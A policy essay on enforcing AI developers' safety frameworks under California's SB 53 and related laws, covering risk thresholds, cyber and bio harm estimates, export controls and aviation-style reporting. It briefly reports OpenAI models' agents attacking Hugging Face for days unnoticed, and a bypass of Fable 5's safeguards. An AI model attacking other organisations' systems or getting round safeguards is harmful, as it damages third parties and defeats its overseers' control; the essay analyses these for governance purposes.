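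Nathan Calvin, general counsel of Encode, an advocacy group that sponsored SB 53, said the wording did not look ambiguous to him. Two other critics, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, agreed. The Midas Project added that an earlier, less capable OpenAI model had already led global benchmarks for completing tasks independently, and that OpenAI should have clarified any unclear rule before the release.

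The critics probably have the better reading. OpenAI's interpretation makes some practical sense, because a model that soon loses track of its task would struggle to carry out complicated sabotage. But OpenAI admitted that it had no robust test for long-range autonomy. It assumed that the model lacked this autonomy, even though it assumed that the model had dangerous hacking ability because it could not rule that out.

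Even if OpenAI broke its framework, a court would have to decide whether doing so also violated SB 53. OpenAI could dispute what counts as large-scale internal use, or whether the whole Preparedness Framework was binding. The attorney general's office told Nolan it could not confirm or deny any investigation. By early December 2026, no public case under SB 53 had followed.

OpenAI's governance framework, which appeared less than four months after the complaint, has no fixed set of safeguards for a model with similar hacking ability, so a comparable complaint would now be harder to bring under SB 53. OpenAI may not have written the framework for this reason, since it also needed one for the EU.

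The dispute also shows a drawback of making companies' own rules binding: a cautious rating can carry more legal risk than a less cautious one. If OpenAI had decided that GPT-5.3-Codex probably fell short of High, instead of giving it a precautionary rating, the rule about extra safeguards would not have applied, and the Midas Project would have had no complaint.

Anthropic's old policy created a similar incentive. Gallagher quotes Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the policy, on the "enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". Karnofsky did not think this pressure had led Anthropic to make unreasonable decisions. SB 53 partly remedies the problem by letting the attorney general act against misleading claims that a model is safe. But its exception for reasonable statements made in good faith would protect many low ratings based on weak tests.

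### The missing risk tiers

The Midas Project made a second accusation in September, this time about the governance framework, in which OpenAI had committed to assess each new model for several kinds of risk and assign it to tiers. *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI published no tiers for the preview of GPT-5.6 in June, the full release in July or GPT-6 Astra in September. The Midas Project therefore alleged at least three violations.

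OpenAI again said it was confident in its compliance. It had assessed the models under its Preparedness Framework, which it called the foundation of its approach. It said the governance framework explained how those practices fitted specific legal requirements.

This reply works reasonably well for biological and chemical weapons, where the two documents use nearly the same definitions, but badly for loss of control, because the Preparedness Framework has no threshold for that risk. SB 53 covers loss of control and requires a company to publish summaries of the assessments it makes under its framework. OpenAI may have assigned its loss-of-control tiers without publishing them, or it may argue that these tiers, most of which it calls exploratory, don't bind it.

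The accusation is easier to check than the one about GPT-5.3-Codex, because anyone can look for the tiers in OpenAI's system cards. The maximum fine would still be modest. OpenAI could owe up to $3 million if each model counts as one violation, or up to $9 million if cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control count separately for each model.

The Midas Project can publicise a violation but can't sue over it under SB 53. Enforcement depends on whether one elected official thinks a missing assessment justifies a lawsuit.

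### Can a state enforce a voluntary promise?

A company may still be liable for a promise it leaves out of its compliance framework. SB 53 prohibits misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk, including statements made outside that framework. If a company claimed to follow its voluntary policy while knowingly ignoring it, the attorney general could seek a fine. The case would be harder if the company broke a promise it had originally meant to keep.

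SB 53 also preserves remedies under other laws, and California's attorney general has already turned to them. In August 2026, his office opened a formal investigation into the attack by OpenAI's models on Hugging Face. The office announced in *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) that it had formally demanded information from OpenAI in September and was also monitoring the wider industry's compliance with state law.

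Pho reports that Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, thinks it is a mistake that the law does not cover the attack. The amendment that OpenAI requested in August would extend the law to models during training and testing, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. Developers would have to monitor these models for conduct that could breach another organisation's security and expose its confidential information.

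California sued OpenAI on November 16. The first page of the attorney general's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair-competition and public-nuisance laws, not SB 53. The complaint alleges that OpenAI misleadingly assured the public that it tested its models in secure environments with robust monitoring. It also alleges that the company did not follow its own internal policies.

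The complaint describes an attack that lasted about two and a half days and involved hundreds of agents. OpenAI has said it learned of the attack only days later, when Hugging Face told it. The state also accuses OpenAI of answering its subpoenas mostly with public information, blog posts and redacted messages.

OpenAI said it had made "an extensive and transparent effort" to understand and address the problem. It also said the lawsuit seemed to single it out over a challenge every major AI lab had identified, according to The Straits Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (2026). No court has yet ruled on the allegations.

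The unfair-competition law has two advantages over SB 53 for the state. It allows a court to order a company to change its behaviour, whereas SB 53 provides only for fines against developers that break their frameworks. It also applies to public assurances wherever a company makes them. Its maximum fine is $2,500 per violation, compared with $1 million under SB 53, but a court could count violations by the number of people who received a misleading statement, and 400 violations would match SB 53's maximum for one.

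Other states have similar laws. The Florida Department of Legal Affairs has sued OpenAI under the state's Deceptive and Unfair Trade Practices Act over harms it attributes to ChatGPT. The department also wants to hold Sam Altman personally liable, which would worry an executive more than a fine on the company.

This route is uncertain, though. The state has to persuade a court that a statement was likely to mislead people, and many frameworks say only that a company "may" take a precaution. A policy is also harder to present as a firm promise if the company openly reserves the right to change it. Breaking a purely internal rule would not mislead the public unless the company had claimed to follow it.

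If California wins, companies will have more reason to keep the promises in their voluntary frameworks, but also to make those promises vague, as they already do in the documents that SB 53 makes binding.

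## Can developers' thresholds be turned into one common legal minimum?

Under SB 53, a company with a vague framework faces the least legal risk. Legislators could change this by setting one threshold for everyone and requiring safeguards from any company whose model crosses it. Companies could still hold themselves to stricter thresholds. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) tries to derive a common minimum from the wording that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already use. It proposes rules for cyberattacks and automated AI research, but concludes that there is too little evidence to propose one for biological weapons.

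### From abilities to expected harm

The companies' cyber thresholds are hard to compare because each company takes a different approach. OpenAI defines its thresholds by what a model can do, Google DeepMind defines its threshold by the extra harm that would result, and Anthropic has no cyber threshold. OpenAI could rate a model High while Google DeepMind found the same model below its threshold, even if they agreed about what the model could do.

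*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) distinguishes capability thresholds from risk thresholds, which limit the likelihood and severity of harm. A regulator could set a risk threshold and leave each company to choose its own capability thresholds and safeguards. Companies would then have a reason to look for cheaper safeguards, and the rule would be less likely to go out of date. Companies would also find it harder to rationalize accepting a risk, because the limit would be set before anyone had estimated the model's risk. Currently, companies often reveal what risk they will accept only through their responses, such as delaying a release, according to a November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025).

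A limit that companies can't change gives them more reason to underestimate the risk. Koessler and colleagues therefore think regulators may need to make their own estimates. Anterola and colleagues use expected harm only to help set a capability threshold, not to approve or block particular releases.

### How the calculation works

For each type of attack, the expected yearly harm is

*N* × *P* × *h*

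where *N* is the number of attempts in a year, *P* is the chance that an attempt succeeds, and *h* is the average harm from a success. The harm that AI adds is the total with AI minus the total without it, summed over all types of attack:

Added harm = Σ (*N*₁*P*₁*h*₁ − *N*₀*P*₀*h*₀)

The subscript 1 marks the figures with AI, and 0 marks the figures without it.

Suppose that without AI, criminals make 1,000 attempts a year at one type of attack, 2% succeed, and each success costs $5 million. The expected harm is $100 million a year. With a new model, they make 1,500 attempts and 3% succeed, so the expected harm rises by $125 million to $225 million. Of that increase, $75 million comes from the 500 additional attempts and $50 million from the higher success rate of the original 1,000.

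Anterola and colleagues then multiply the added harm by a release factor, which reflects how easily attackers can use the model. Unfiltered public access through an API, an interface for software developers, has a factor of 1. Publishing the weights has a factor of 2, because the developer's safeguards no longer apply. Some of the other factors vary with the attacker's skill, so the table uses the values for mid-level attackers, such as gangs that demand ransoms from large companies.

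| How the company releases the model | Release factor | Added harm in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Published weights | 2 | $250 million |
| Unfiltered public access | 1 | $125 million |
| Public access with safety filters | 0.55 | $69 million |
| Vetted customers only | 0.009 | $1.1 million |
| Internal use only | About 0 | About 0 |

If the law allowed $100 million of added harm a year, the company could release the model with filters but could not offer unfiltered public access. Two companies with equally capable models could therefore face different requirements if they released their models differently.

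### Cyberattacks

Anterola and colleagues applied this method to Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model from April 2026. They started from an estimate that cybercrime without AI costs about $500 billion a year, plausibly between $100 billion and $1 trillion. They divided that total among ten types of attack, from phishing to the disruption of critical infrastructure, and chose numbers of attempts, success rates and losses consistent with that total.

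On these assumptions, unfiltered public access to Mythos Preview would add $67.9 billion of harm a year. Safety filters would reduce this to $39.3 billion, and limiting access to vetted customers would reduce it to $0.32 billion. The paper compares these figures with $1 billion, the amount of property damage in SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk. To bring annual harm below that amount, safeguards would have to cut attackers' effective access to about 1.5% of what unfiltered public access gives them.

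The estimate could be too high or too low. It leaves out the help that AI gives to defenders, who are probably best at stopping common attacks such as phishing. If AI helped them prevent three-quarters of the added harm from common attacks, the total would fall to $30.7 billion. But the estimate also leaves out any help the model gives to existing criminals, because it counts only additional attempts. If existing criminals' attempts succeeded at the higher rates assumed for the additional ones, the same figures would give a total of about $164 billion.

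A bigger problem is that the total is little help in deciding where to set the threshold. Most of the total comes from common attacks, so even a model that could not break into a company network on its own would add about $49.9 billion, almost fifty times the reference amount.

The proposed trigger is therefore a practical test rather than the dollar figure. In the test, a model tries to carry out a 32-step attack on a simulated company network. Safeguards would become compulsory once a model could complete the whole attack with a fixed amount of computing power. The amount matters because models get further with more computing power. No model from before 2026 had succeeded. In April 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed the attack in two of ten attempts, and Mythos Preview did so in six of ten.

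OpenAI rated GPT-5.5 as High and added safeguards before releasing it. Mythos Preview did better on the test, but Anthropic's voluntary policy had no cyber threshold. The common minimum would have required safeguards for both models.

The proposed rule lets one lucky attempt decide the result, which it was meant to prevent. It requires the lower end of a confidence interval for the success rate to be above zero, but with the method chosen, this happens whenever the model succeeds even once. A model that succeeds 1% of the time would have about a 10% chance of triggering the rule in ten attempts and a 63% chance in a hundred. A law would need to set the same number of attempts for every developer and would probably need to require more than one success.

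Models have also improved since April. GPT-6.2 Astra has a perfect record on the AI Security Institute's hardest test, so a rule that distinguishes some success from none probably can't separate today's best models. Anterola and colleagues propose higher levels for models that find unknown flaws or break into well-protected systems without help. But only OpenAI has a threshold for the highest level, so there is no shared wording to base a common minimum on.

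### Why expected yearly harm differs from SB 53's test

SB 53's $1 billion threshold applies to losses from a single incident, while Anterola and colleagues add up a year's expected losses. In the invented example, AI causes 25 additional successful attacks a year, each costing $5 million. If AI caused 1,000 additional attacks, the losses would total $5 billion, but no single attack would come close to SB 53's threshold.

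The reverse can also happen. Suppose a model creates a one-in-1,000 chance each year of an attack that destroys $10 billion of property. Its expected harm is $10 million a year, a hundredth of the reference amount, although the attack would cause ten times the damage threshold in SB 53's definition.

A limit on expected yearly harm is therefore stricter than SB 53's definition for frequent small crimes and looser for rare disasters. Legislators worried mainly about disasters would need a separate limit on the chance of a very large incident. The two measures also count different losses, because the $500 billion estimate includes what companies spend defending against and responding to attacks.

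### Biological weapons

Wording is less of a problem in biology. All three companies have a lower threshold for helping people with limited expertise or resources, and they mean similar things by it. But the formula needs numbers that nobody has. Almost no one has attempted a sophisticated biological attack, nobody has observed the success rate, and the number of casualties is hypothetical. Researchers can check estimates of cybercrime against real break-ins, but they have no comparable record for biology.

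Anterola and colleagues divide a biological attack into six stages: planning, acquiring the materials, enhancing the agent, preparing it for use, spreading it, and evading detection. The overall chance of success is the product of the chances of passing each stage. If attackers already have an 80% chance of planning successfully, even perfect planning advice can raise their overall chance by only a quarter. Raising the chance of passing a later stage from 1% to 10% would make overall success ten times as likely.

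Current tests mostly cover planning and laboratory knowledge, but automated laboratories and AI tools for designing proteins may make the later stages easier. Attackers may also have several ways to acquire or spread an agent, in which case an estimate based on only one would be too low.

Anthropic came closest to testing the whole process in a series of trials that compared how well people wrote laboratory protocols with and without its models. Claude Opus 4 raised scores by a factor of 1.82 and Opus 4.5 by 1.97, just below the factor of 2 that Anthropic had set in advance as a warning sign. Anthropic then judged Opus 4.6 slightly less helpful than Opus 4.5. The trials were small, Anthropic reported no margins of error, and outsiders can't repeat the trials, so the differences between models may mean very little.

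Anterola and colleagues propose a rule that could apply once better evidence exists. Experts would estimate how much AI helps at each stage of an attack, and a computer simulation would combine their estimates. The legal minimum would require safeguards if at least a tenth of the simulated scenarios showed AI more than doubling the chance of a successful attack, mainly by helping to acquire, prepare or spread the agent. This would turn the precautionary rating into a numerical rule. But the rule would cover only attacks with mass casualties, so it would miss many attacks that exceed SB 53's figure of 50 deaths or serious injuries.

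### Automated AI research

Automated research can contribute to many kinds of harm, but nobody knows how to estimate how much it contributes. Anterola and colleagues therefore measure the speed of progress instead. Their common minimum applies if a company's models improve at least five times as fast as a fixed historical trend over at least three months.

This comes from OpenAI's Critical threshold for self-improvement, with "several months" read as three. The doubling in Anthropic's threshold is taken to last a year, so both thresholds require the same extra progress. A company makes two years' progress if it doubles its rate for a year, and 15 months' progress if it goes five times as fast for three months. Both are a year more than it would normally make in that time.

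The paper tests the rule on Mythos Preview using Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Mythos Preview scored 161, about 134 days after Claude Opus 4.5 scored 145, which is a rate of 43.6 points a year. Anthropic's earlier models had improved by about 16.4 points a year. Progress was therefore 2.7 times as fast as the earlier trend, which is below the rule's minimum.

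A common minimum set at the threshold companies would reach last is easier for all of them to accept, but it can miss large increases in the rate of progress. A company that progressed at four times the normal rate for two years would gain six extra years of progress without reaching that minimum, although it would pass Anthropic's doubling threshold in the first year.

The rule also measures progress only after it has happened. A company could delay releasing a model to make its progress look slower, so outside auditors would need to know when each model finished training. The rule doesn't establish whether AI caused the acceleration, though one argument for the rule is that very fast progress would justify precautions whatever caused it.

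### OpenAI's proposal for shared standards

OpenAI has proposed a different common measure. In a November 2025 statement, it first suggested that leading developers agree on shared safety principles. In September 2026, it called for common measurements and incident reporting in *Building standards for the next phase of AI*. OpenAI's most ambitious proposal came on November 30 in *People must remain in control of the future*, by Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and the company. They propose limiting how capable superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) may become relative to people. The limits could loosen as safety methods and human abilities improve.

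Under OpenAI's proposal, all companies would use the same measure of progress, show that they had adequate safeguards before passing each threshold, and base the first threshold on whether people could still monitor what models do. Constantin (2026) noted in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that OpenAI did not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that exceeded it. In *People must remain in control of the future*, a commentary on the proposal, Downes (2026) called it a fancy way of saying there are no limits. That criticism is fair as long as nobody has chosen a number for the limit.

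OpenAI's preferred measure is perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text, with lower scores being better. A perplexity of 10 means that the model's prediction of the next piece of text is, on average, as uncertain as a choice among ten equally likely options. Companies' results would be comparable only if they used the same text and scoring method.

A perplexity limit would be more likely than the computing cutoffs in current laws to catch a capable model trained efficiently. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes Tenobrus of METR, who thinks perplexity is much better than computing power alone for this reason but doubts it is exactly the right measure.

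A perplexity limit would miss improvements from reinforcement learning, which happens after the stage of training that perplexity measures. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3, which were about equally good at predicting text. o3 had a capability score of 149, compared with 127 for GPT-4o, largely because of reinforcement learning. Such a limit would give companies a reason to rely more on reinforcement learning, which has its own safety problems, and they could also look for better training methods while they waited.

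Anthropic has raised these problems itself but has not rejected shared measures. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), its chief science officer published Anthropic's own results and offered to work with other companies on shared measures. He describes OpenAI's idea as limits that each company would adopt individually, so the proposal is closer to an agreement between companies than to a legal minimum. OpenAI has separately asked governments to set shared standards for when development should slow or stop.

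Perplexity also can't replace the tests that Anterola and colleagues use, because a model's general ability doesn't show which attacks the model could help with. A regulator might be able to use perplexity as an early warning, to choose which models to test before companies finish training them.

### Would a common minimum become a maximum?

Strict companies might relax their safeguards once the law defined how much was enough. Suppose the law in the earlier two-company game requires safeguards halfway between strict and loose. A company that relaxes to this minimum while its rival stays strict saves 1.5 of the 3 units it spent on safeguards and takes 1 unit of business from the rival. It also adds 2 units to each company's expected accident costs, so it ends up half a unit better off.

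Both companies would therefore relax until they just met the legal minimum, and each would get 4.5 units. That is less than the 7 they would get if both stayed strict, but more than the 2 they get when they can relax completely. In this game, the minimum does become a maximum, but both companies are still better off with the law.

A legal minimum would also limit the decline that competitor clauses can cause, because neither company could legally go below it.

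Some companies would probably stay above a common legal minimum. OpenAI and Anthropic have kept voluntary rules that go beyond SB 53 in the year since it took effect. Anthropic dropped its promise to pause during that time, but by its own account not because of the new law. This is only weak evidence about a common threshold, because SB 53 doesn't contain one. Legislators could reduce the danger of companies lowering their standards to the minimum by keeping the duty to follow a company's own framework and adding the minimum to it.

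### Do the numbers give false precision?

A figure like $67.9 billion is much less exact than it looks. The release factors are the paper's own assumptions, and two of its methods for estimating how often Mythos Preview would complete a network attack gave 60% and 8.4%.

Even if cybercrime costs only $100 billion a year, the method gives $13.6 billion of added harm from unfiltered public access, far above the $1 billion reference amount. The result for vetted customers is less certain, because it would also exceed $1 billion if their release factors were a little more than three times as high. Whether a company passes could therefore depend on an untested assumption, so Anterola and colleagues treat the result for vetted customers as something for auditors to check.

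The main defence of the numbers is that people can see what to challenge. A critic can ask for evidence that vetting keeps out more than 99% of mid-level attackers, but would find it much harder to challenge a company's judgement that its safeguards "sufficiently" reduce a risk. This is a good argument for publishing the calculation, but not for writing the result into a statute. A law could instead use the practical cyber test, which doesn't depend on the dollar estimates.

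### Could the leading companies write it to suit themselves?

The companies that would have to follow a common minimum are also proposing what it should contain. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, criticises Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, for asking the government to impose his proposals on all frontier companies. Amodei acknowledged in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that Anthropic's support for regulation gets it accused of regulatory capture, or shaping the rules for its own benefit.

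One reply is that a threshold based on dangerous abilities would place little burden on newcomers with weaker models. They would have to pay for tests but would need the safeguards only if their models crossed the threshold. Independent researchers can also do the calculations. Anterola and colleagues, for example, worked through a research programme, and their listed affiliations are Brown University and a French AI safety centre, not AI companies.

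That reply is less convincing for companies that publish their models' weights. By the paper's estimate, a model as capable as Mythos Preview would add $135.8 billion of harm a year if its weights were public. The developer could not add filters or vet users after release. A strict limit could therefore prevent Moonshot from publishing such a model while letting OpenAI and Anthropic sell access to theirs. There is a real safety reason for treating the companies differently, but doing so would also help the two that have campaigned most openly for common rules.

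The leading companies could also make the minimum too lenient. If regulators derive it from the companies' frameworks, each company can weaken the future law by loosening its framework first. The current wording can be a useful starting point, but regulators would need to set the threshold themselves and keep it in place when companies revise their policies.

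## How else could regulators use developers' own ratings?

Regulators could attach legal consequences to developers' ratings and let companies keep their own thresholds. If they set a single legal threshold instead, they would ignore most of what a rating contains, including the test results, the doubts and the reasons for caution. They could attach consequences in at least four ways, each of which would also give developers a reason to rate their models differently.

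### A high rating triggers a duty

A law could require a developer that rates a model as dangerous to notify the government, let outsiders test the model, or wait a fixed time before releasing it. Officials would then know which models need attention, often months before release.

OpenAI did much of this voluntarily in August. When it announced that Astra might have reached the Critical level, OpenAI said it would work with government agencies and selected safety organisations to test the model.

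The federal government's own scheme has a different trigger, based on models' hacking abilities. The executive order of June 2, 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register), directs officials to develop a classified test of these abilities. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) then decides which models are dangerous enough to count as "covered frontier models". A developer can ask whether a model it is still working on qualifies, and can give officials access for up to 30 days before sharing the model with other trusted partners. All of this is voluntary, and the order explicitly does not authorise compulsory licensing.

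If a duty depends on the developer's own rating, the developer can avoid the duty by lowering the rating. A government test prevents this, but only for the abilities it measures. The June order covers hacking but not biology, so a high rating in biology triggers no duty under it. Tech Policy Press argues that any trigger should be only a first screen, followed by tests for dangerous abilities and checks for changes made after the original training.

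The government also needs people to do the testing. According to the Brennan Center's *Trump’s Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026), the administration has cut a third of the staff at the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, one of three agencies responsible for setting up the tests.

### An auditor disputes the rating

Regulators could also require a developer to give its rating, test results and reasoning to an auditor, who could repeat some of the tests and publish a different conclusion. Low ratings would need the closest attention, because they allow a company to release a model without extra safeguards. The audits that Illinois will require cover safety practices, so auditors may never check whether a rating is right.

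Bank regulators have long used banks' own risk ratings. Under the Basel II rules, introduced in the 2000s, large banks can use their own estimates of how likely borrowers are to default when they calculate how much capital they must hold. A higher estimate usually means more capital, which is expensive. Supervisors have to approve the banks' methods, but Behn, Haselmann and Vig, in *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (2022), studied loans in Germany and found that banks still systematically underreported risk, especially the banks that gained most from doing so.

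Those researchers could compare the banks' estimates with what borrowers later did. An auditor of a biology rating will rarely have outcomes to check it against, and so will have to argue about the quality of the tests. A company that can choose and pay its own auditor may also look for one that rarely disputes its ratings.

### The strictest practice becomes evidence of reasonable care

In a negligence case, common industry practice is evidence of what counts as reasonable care, but it isn't conclusive. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a US appeals court held the owner of two tugs liable after barges sank in a storm. The tugs had no working radios and missed the weather warnings. Most tug companies did not supply radios at the time, but the court reasoned that a whole industry could be slow to adopt a sensible precaution.

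A court could treat a strict AI developer's safeguards the same way. If one company isolates a model with Astra's abilities and a rival doesn't, the first company's practice is evidence that isolation was possible without too great a burden.

This approach can discourage developers from publishing strict rules, because future plaintiffs can use those rules as a standard against them. Rule 407 of the US Federal Rules of Evidence addresses a similar problem. It generally bars plaintiffs from using repairs made after an accident to prove negligence, partly because owners might otherwise put off the repairs. The rule does not cover a precautionary rating that a developer gives before any accident.

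Regulators could instead reward developers with a safe harbour. Since 2018, Ohio has given businesses a legal defence against some lawsuits over data breaches if their security programmes reasonably conform to a recognised standard. An AI version would fail if it protected any company that followed its own framework, because the vaguest framework would be the easiest to follow. Protection would need to depend on an outside standard and on what the company actually did.

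### The best practice becomes next year's minimum

For hazardous air pollutants, the US Clean Air Act requires existing plants to limit emissions at least as well as the average of the best-performing 12% in their category, or of the best five if the category has fewer than 30 plants. The standard is based on what plants have achieved, so a company's promises don't affect it.

Suppose regulators applied the rule for small categories to AI developers by measuring how often each company's safeguards block a fixed set of attempts to get help with a cyberattack. The best five companies block 99%, 98%, 96%, 92% and 90%, so next year's minimum is their average, 95%. Three companies already meet it, and the rest have to improve.

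With so few companies, each can strongly affect the minimum. If the leader let its score fall from 99% to 89% and stayed in the top five, the minimum would drop to 93%. In an industry with 200 plants, the best 12% would be 24 plants, so a single plant could move the average far less. A developer might therefore hold back a good safeguard to avoid being legally required to maintain it. It might also adopt a safeguard to raise the minimum, if that would hurt its rivals more.

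Regulators would also need something they can measure as consistently as the weight of a pollutant, because a block rate depends on who wrote the attempts and how hard they tried. They would also have to review the rules more often. The Clean Air Act calls for a review of these standards every eight years, and Anthropic revised its policy five times in 2026.

### When does a frank rating pay?

All four uses can make a high rating more expensive. Let *C* be the extra cost to a developer of rating a model high, *q* the chance that someone exposes a falsely low rating, and *F* the penalty if that happens. A developer that cares only about money will give a frank rating if

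*C* ≤ *q* × *F*

Suppose a high rating costs $40 million, mostly through delay, and a false rating has a 10% chance of being exposed. The penalty would have to be at least $400 million to deter a false rating, which is 400 times SB 53's maximum fine for one violation. If the government tested half of all low-rated models and always caught the false ratings, a penalty of $80 million would be enough. If the government also halved the cost of a high rating by shortening the delay, the penalty needed would fall to $40 million.

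Regulators can encourage honesty without enormous fines by testing models that developers rate low and by making high ratings less burdensome. But a developer can get a low rating without lying, by choosing a harder cutoff or stopping testing early. Fines for false statements don't address tests that the developer never ran, so the law would have to require certain tests as well.

### Did Washington punish a frank warning?

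Anthropic is the company most often cited as having been harmed by its frankness. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) recounts that in April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model it repeatedly described as too dangerous for the general public because of its hacking skills. Anthropic first gave it to 12 partners, who could use it to find and fix flaws in their own software. On June 9 it released two versions of a newer model, Mythos 5 for selected partners and Fable 5, with much stronger safeguards, for the public.

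On June 11, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent that Amazon's researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. He also said he was concerned about the hacking abilities of all the leading models. The next day, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model, even inside the United States. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone. The department lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned on July 1.

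Officials and other sources have given several reasons for the order:

- The department's letter cited the risk that military intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia would use the models, according to Freifeld and Shepardson, in *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*.
- An official quoted in Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026) pointed to another company's claim that it could bypass the safeguards, and to a failed attempt to get Anthropic to pause the release.
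- Albergotti (2026), in *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*, reported suspicions that a group linked to China had used Mythos.
- Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export-control bureau, told Congress in July that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation of the risk, as S&P Global (2026) reported.

None of these reasons is a rating by Anthropic, whose voluntary policy had no cyber threshold to base one on. Anthropic's public warnings probably had an indirect effect. The Brennan Center says the release of Mythos helped motivate the June order, and the NSA was pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out. But security agencies had worked with Anthropic on the release of Mythos, so they may have been reacting to what the model could do rather than to Anthropic's warnings.

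Anthropic's reassurances may have mattered more than its warnings. It had justified releasing Fable 5 by saying that the safeguards contained the model's hacking skills, and Amazon's finding cast doubt on that. In Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, a senior official blamed the company's response to the problem. An unnamed policy expert added that the administration is tough when a company that leads the conversation on AI safety appears reluctant to address a concern. A reputation for caution could therefore lead officials to hold a company to a higher standard. But this is one outsider's interpretation, and a source close to Anthropic denies that the company refused to fix anything.

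Anthropic's relations with the government were already bad. In February, the Pentagon had labelled the company a supply-chain risk after it refused to allow certain military uses of its models. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* noted that it was unclear why the government had singled out Anthropic, and that some observers suspected a political motive.

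The bypass itself seems to have posed little danger. Anthropic reported in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that every model it tried could produce the same demonstration of an attack, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5. Anthropic still added a filter that blocks the technique more than 99% of the time but also interrupts more ordinary programming work. It also began working with Amazon, Microsoft and Google to draft a common severity scale for bypasses. The scale would score how far a bypass takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone can turn it into a real attack, and how easily others can find it. With such a scale, officials could have asked for a severity score before deciding whether to act.

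### Two OpenAI models

In late June, the government asked OpenAI to limit the first release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners. A source in Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) said officials intervened because the model had "Mythos-like" capability. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* stated that the model did not cross the company's threshold for Critical, its top risk level, in cybersecurity, so the lower rating did not prevent the request. After further government testing, OpenAI released the model widely on July 9. A White House official said in Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026) that no permission was "required or granted".

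OpenAI gave Astra the higher rating, Critical, on September 1. The government reviewed the model before release, and Sam Altman called the review a "productive process" in Axios' *Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances* (2026).

| Model | Developer's own view of its hacking ability | Government response | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | No formal threshold, but strong public warnings about Mythos | Compulsory export controls | 18 days |
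| GPT-5.6 | Below Critical | Request for a limited first release | About two weeks |
| GPT-6 Astra | Critical | Voluntary review before release | Up to 30 days under the federal order |

The model with the highest formal rating received the mildest known government response, which is evidence against the idea that Washington simply punishes high ratings. It doesn't prove that developers benefit from being frank, because OpenAI had better relations with the administration and the government had reportedly finished its voluntary framework by the time it reviewed Astra.

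Developers still have reason to worry because they can't predict how officials will respond. Conner (2026) reports in *The Many Open Questions* that the framework remained unpublished in October. Kessler has warned that companies not following the voluntary process know his bureau has "tools at our disposal". Conner argues in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that the scheme is voluntary in name only.

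The legal basis for those tools is also uncertain. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) notes that the department had previously advised companies that remote access to software was not an export. One of Anthropic's customers has challenged the June order in court. If developers don't know which admission might lead to a similar order, they have a reason to put fewer doubts in writing.

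The episode could also discourage people who find flaws from reporting them. Amazon, an Anthropic investor, promptly told the company about the bypass, but after officials heard of it, both models were unavailable for more than two weeks.

### A lawsuit built on warnings

Private plaintiffs have made more direct use of companies' own statements. On November 12, Public Citizen and other nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division to block further development of the most advanced models. The suit relies on California's laws against unfair business practices and cites company leaders' warnings that AI could threaten humanity, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026).

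These are general warnings about the technology, not ratings of particular models. A rating would often be more useful to a plaintiff, because it is dated, covers one product and comes with test results. If the suit succeeds, company lawyers will probably want to review safety reports more closely before publication, even if regulators encourage candour.

### What aviation did about the same problem

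In December 1974, a TWA airliner crashed into a mountain while approaching Dulles airport near Washington, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood an ambiguous instruction about when to descend. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the mountain. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) responded in 1975 with a programme for reporting such mistakes. Pilots were reluctant to confess to the agency that could take away their licences, so in 1976 NASA, which has no power to punish them, began collecting the reports instead. The programme, the Aviation Safety Reporting System, works as follows:

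1. A pilot, air traffic controller or other aviation worker sends NASA a report, within ten days if they want protection from penalties.
2. NASA removes the details that could identify the person and returns proof that the report arrived.
3. Analysts look for hazards and send out alerts.
4. If the FAA learns of a violation from another source, it can still record it, but it does not fine the person or suspend their licence.

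The protection doesn't cover deliberate violations, crimes, accidents, or people with a recent violation on their record. Accident investigators work separately and don't depend on anyone volunteering information.

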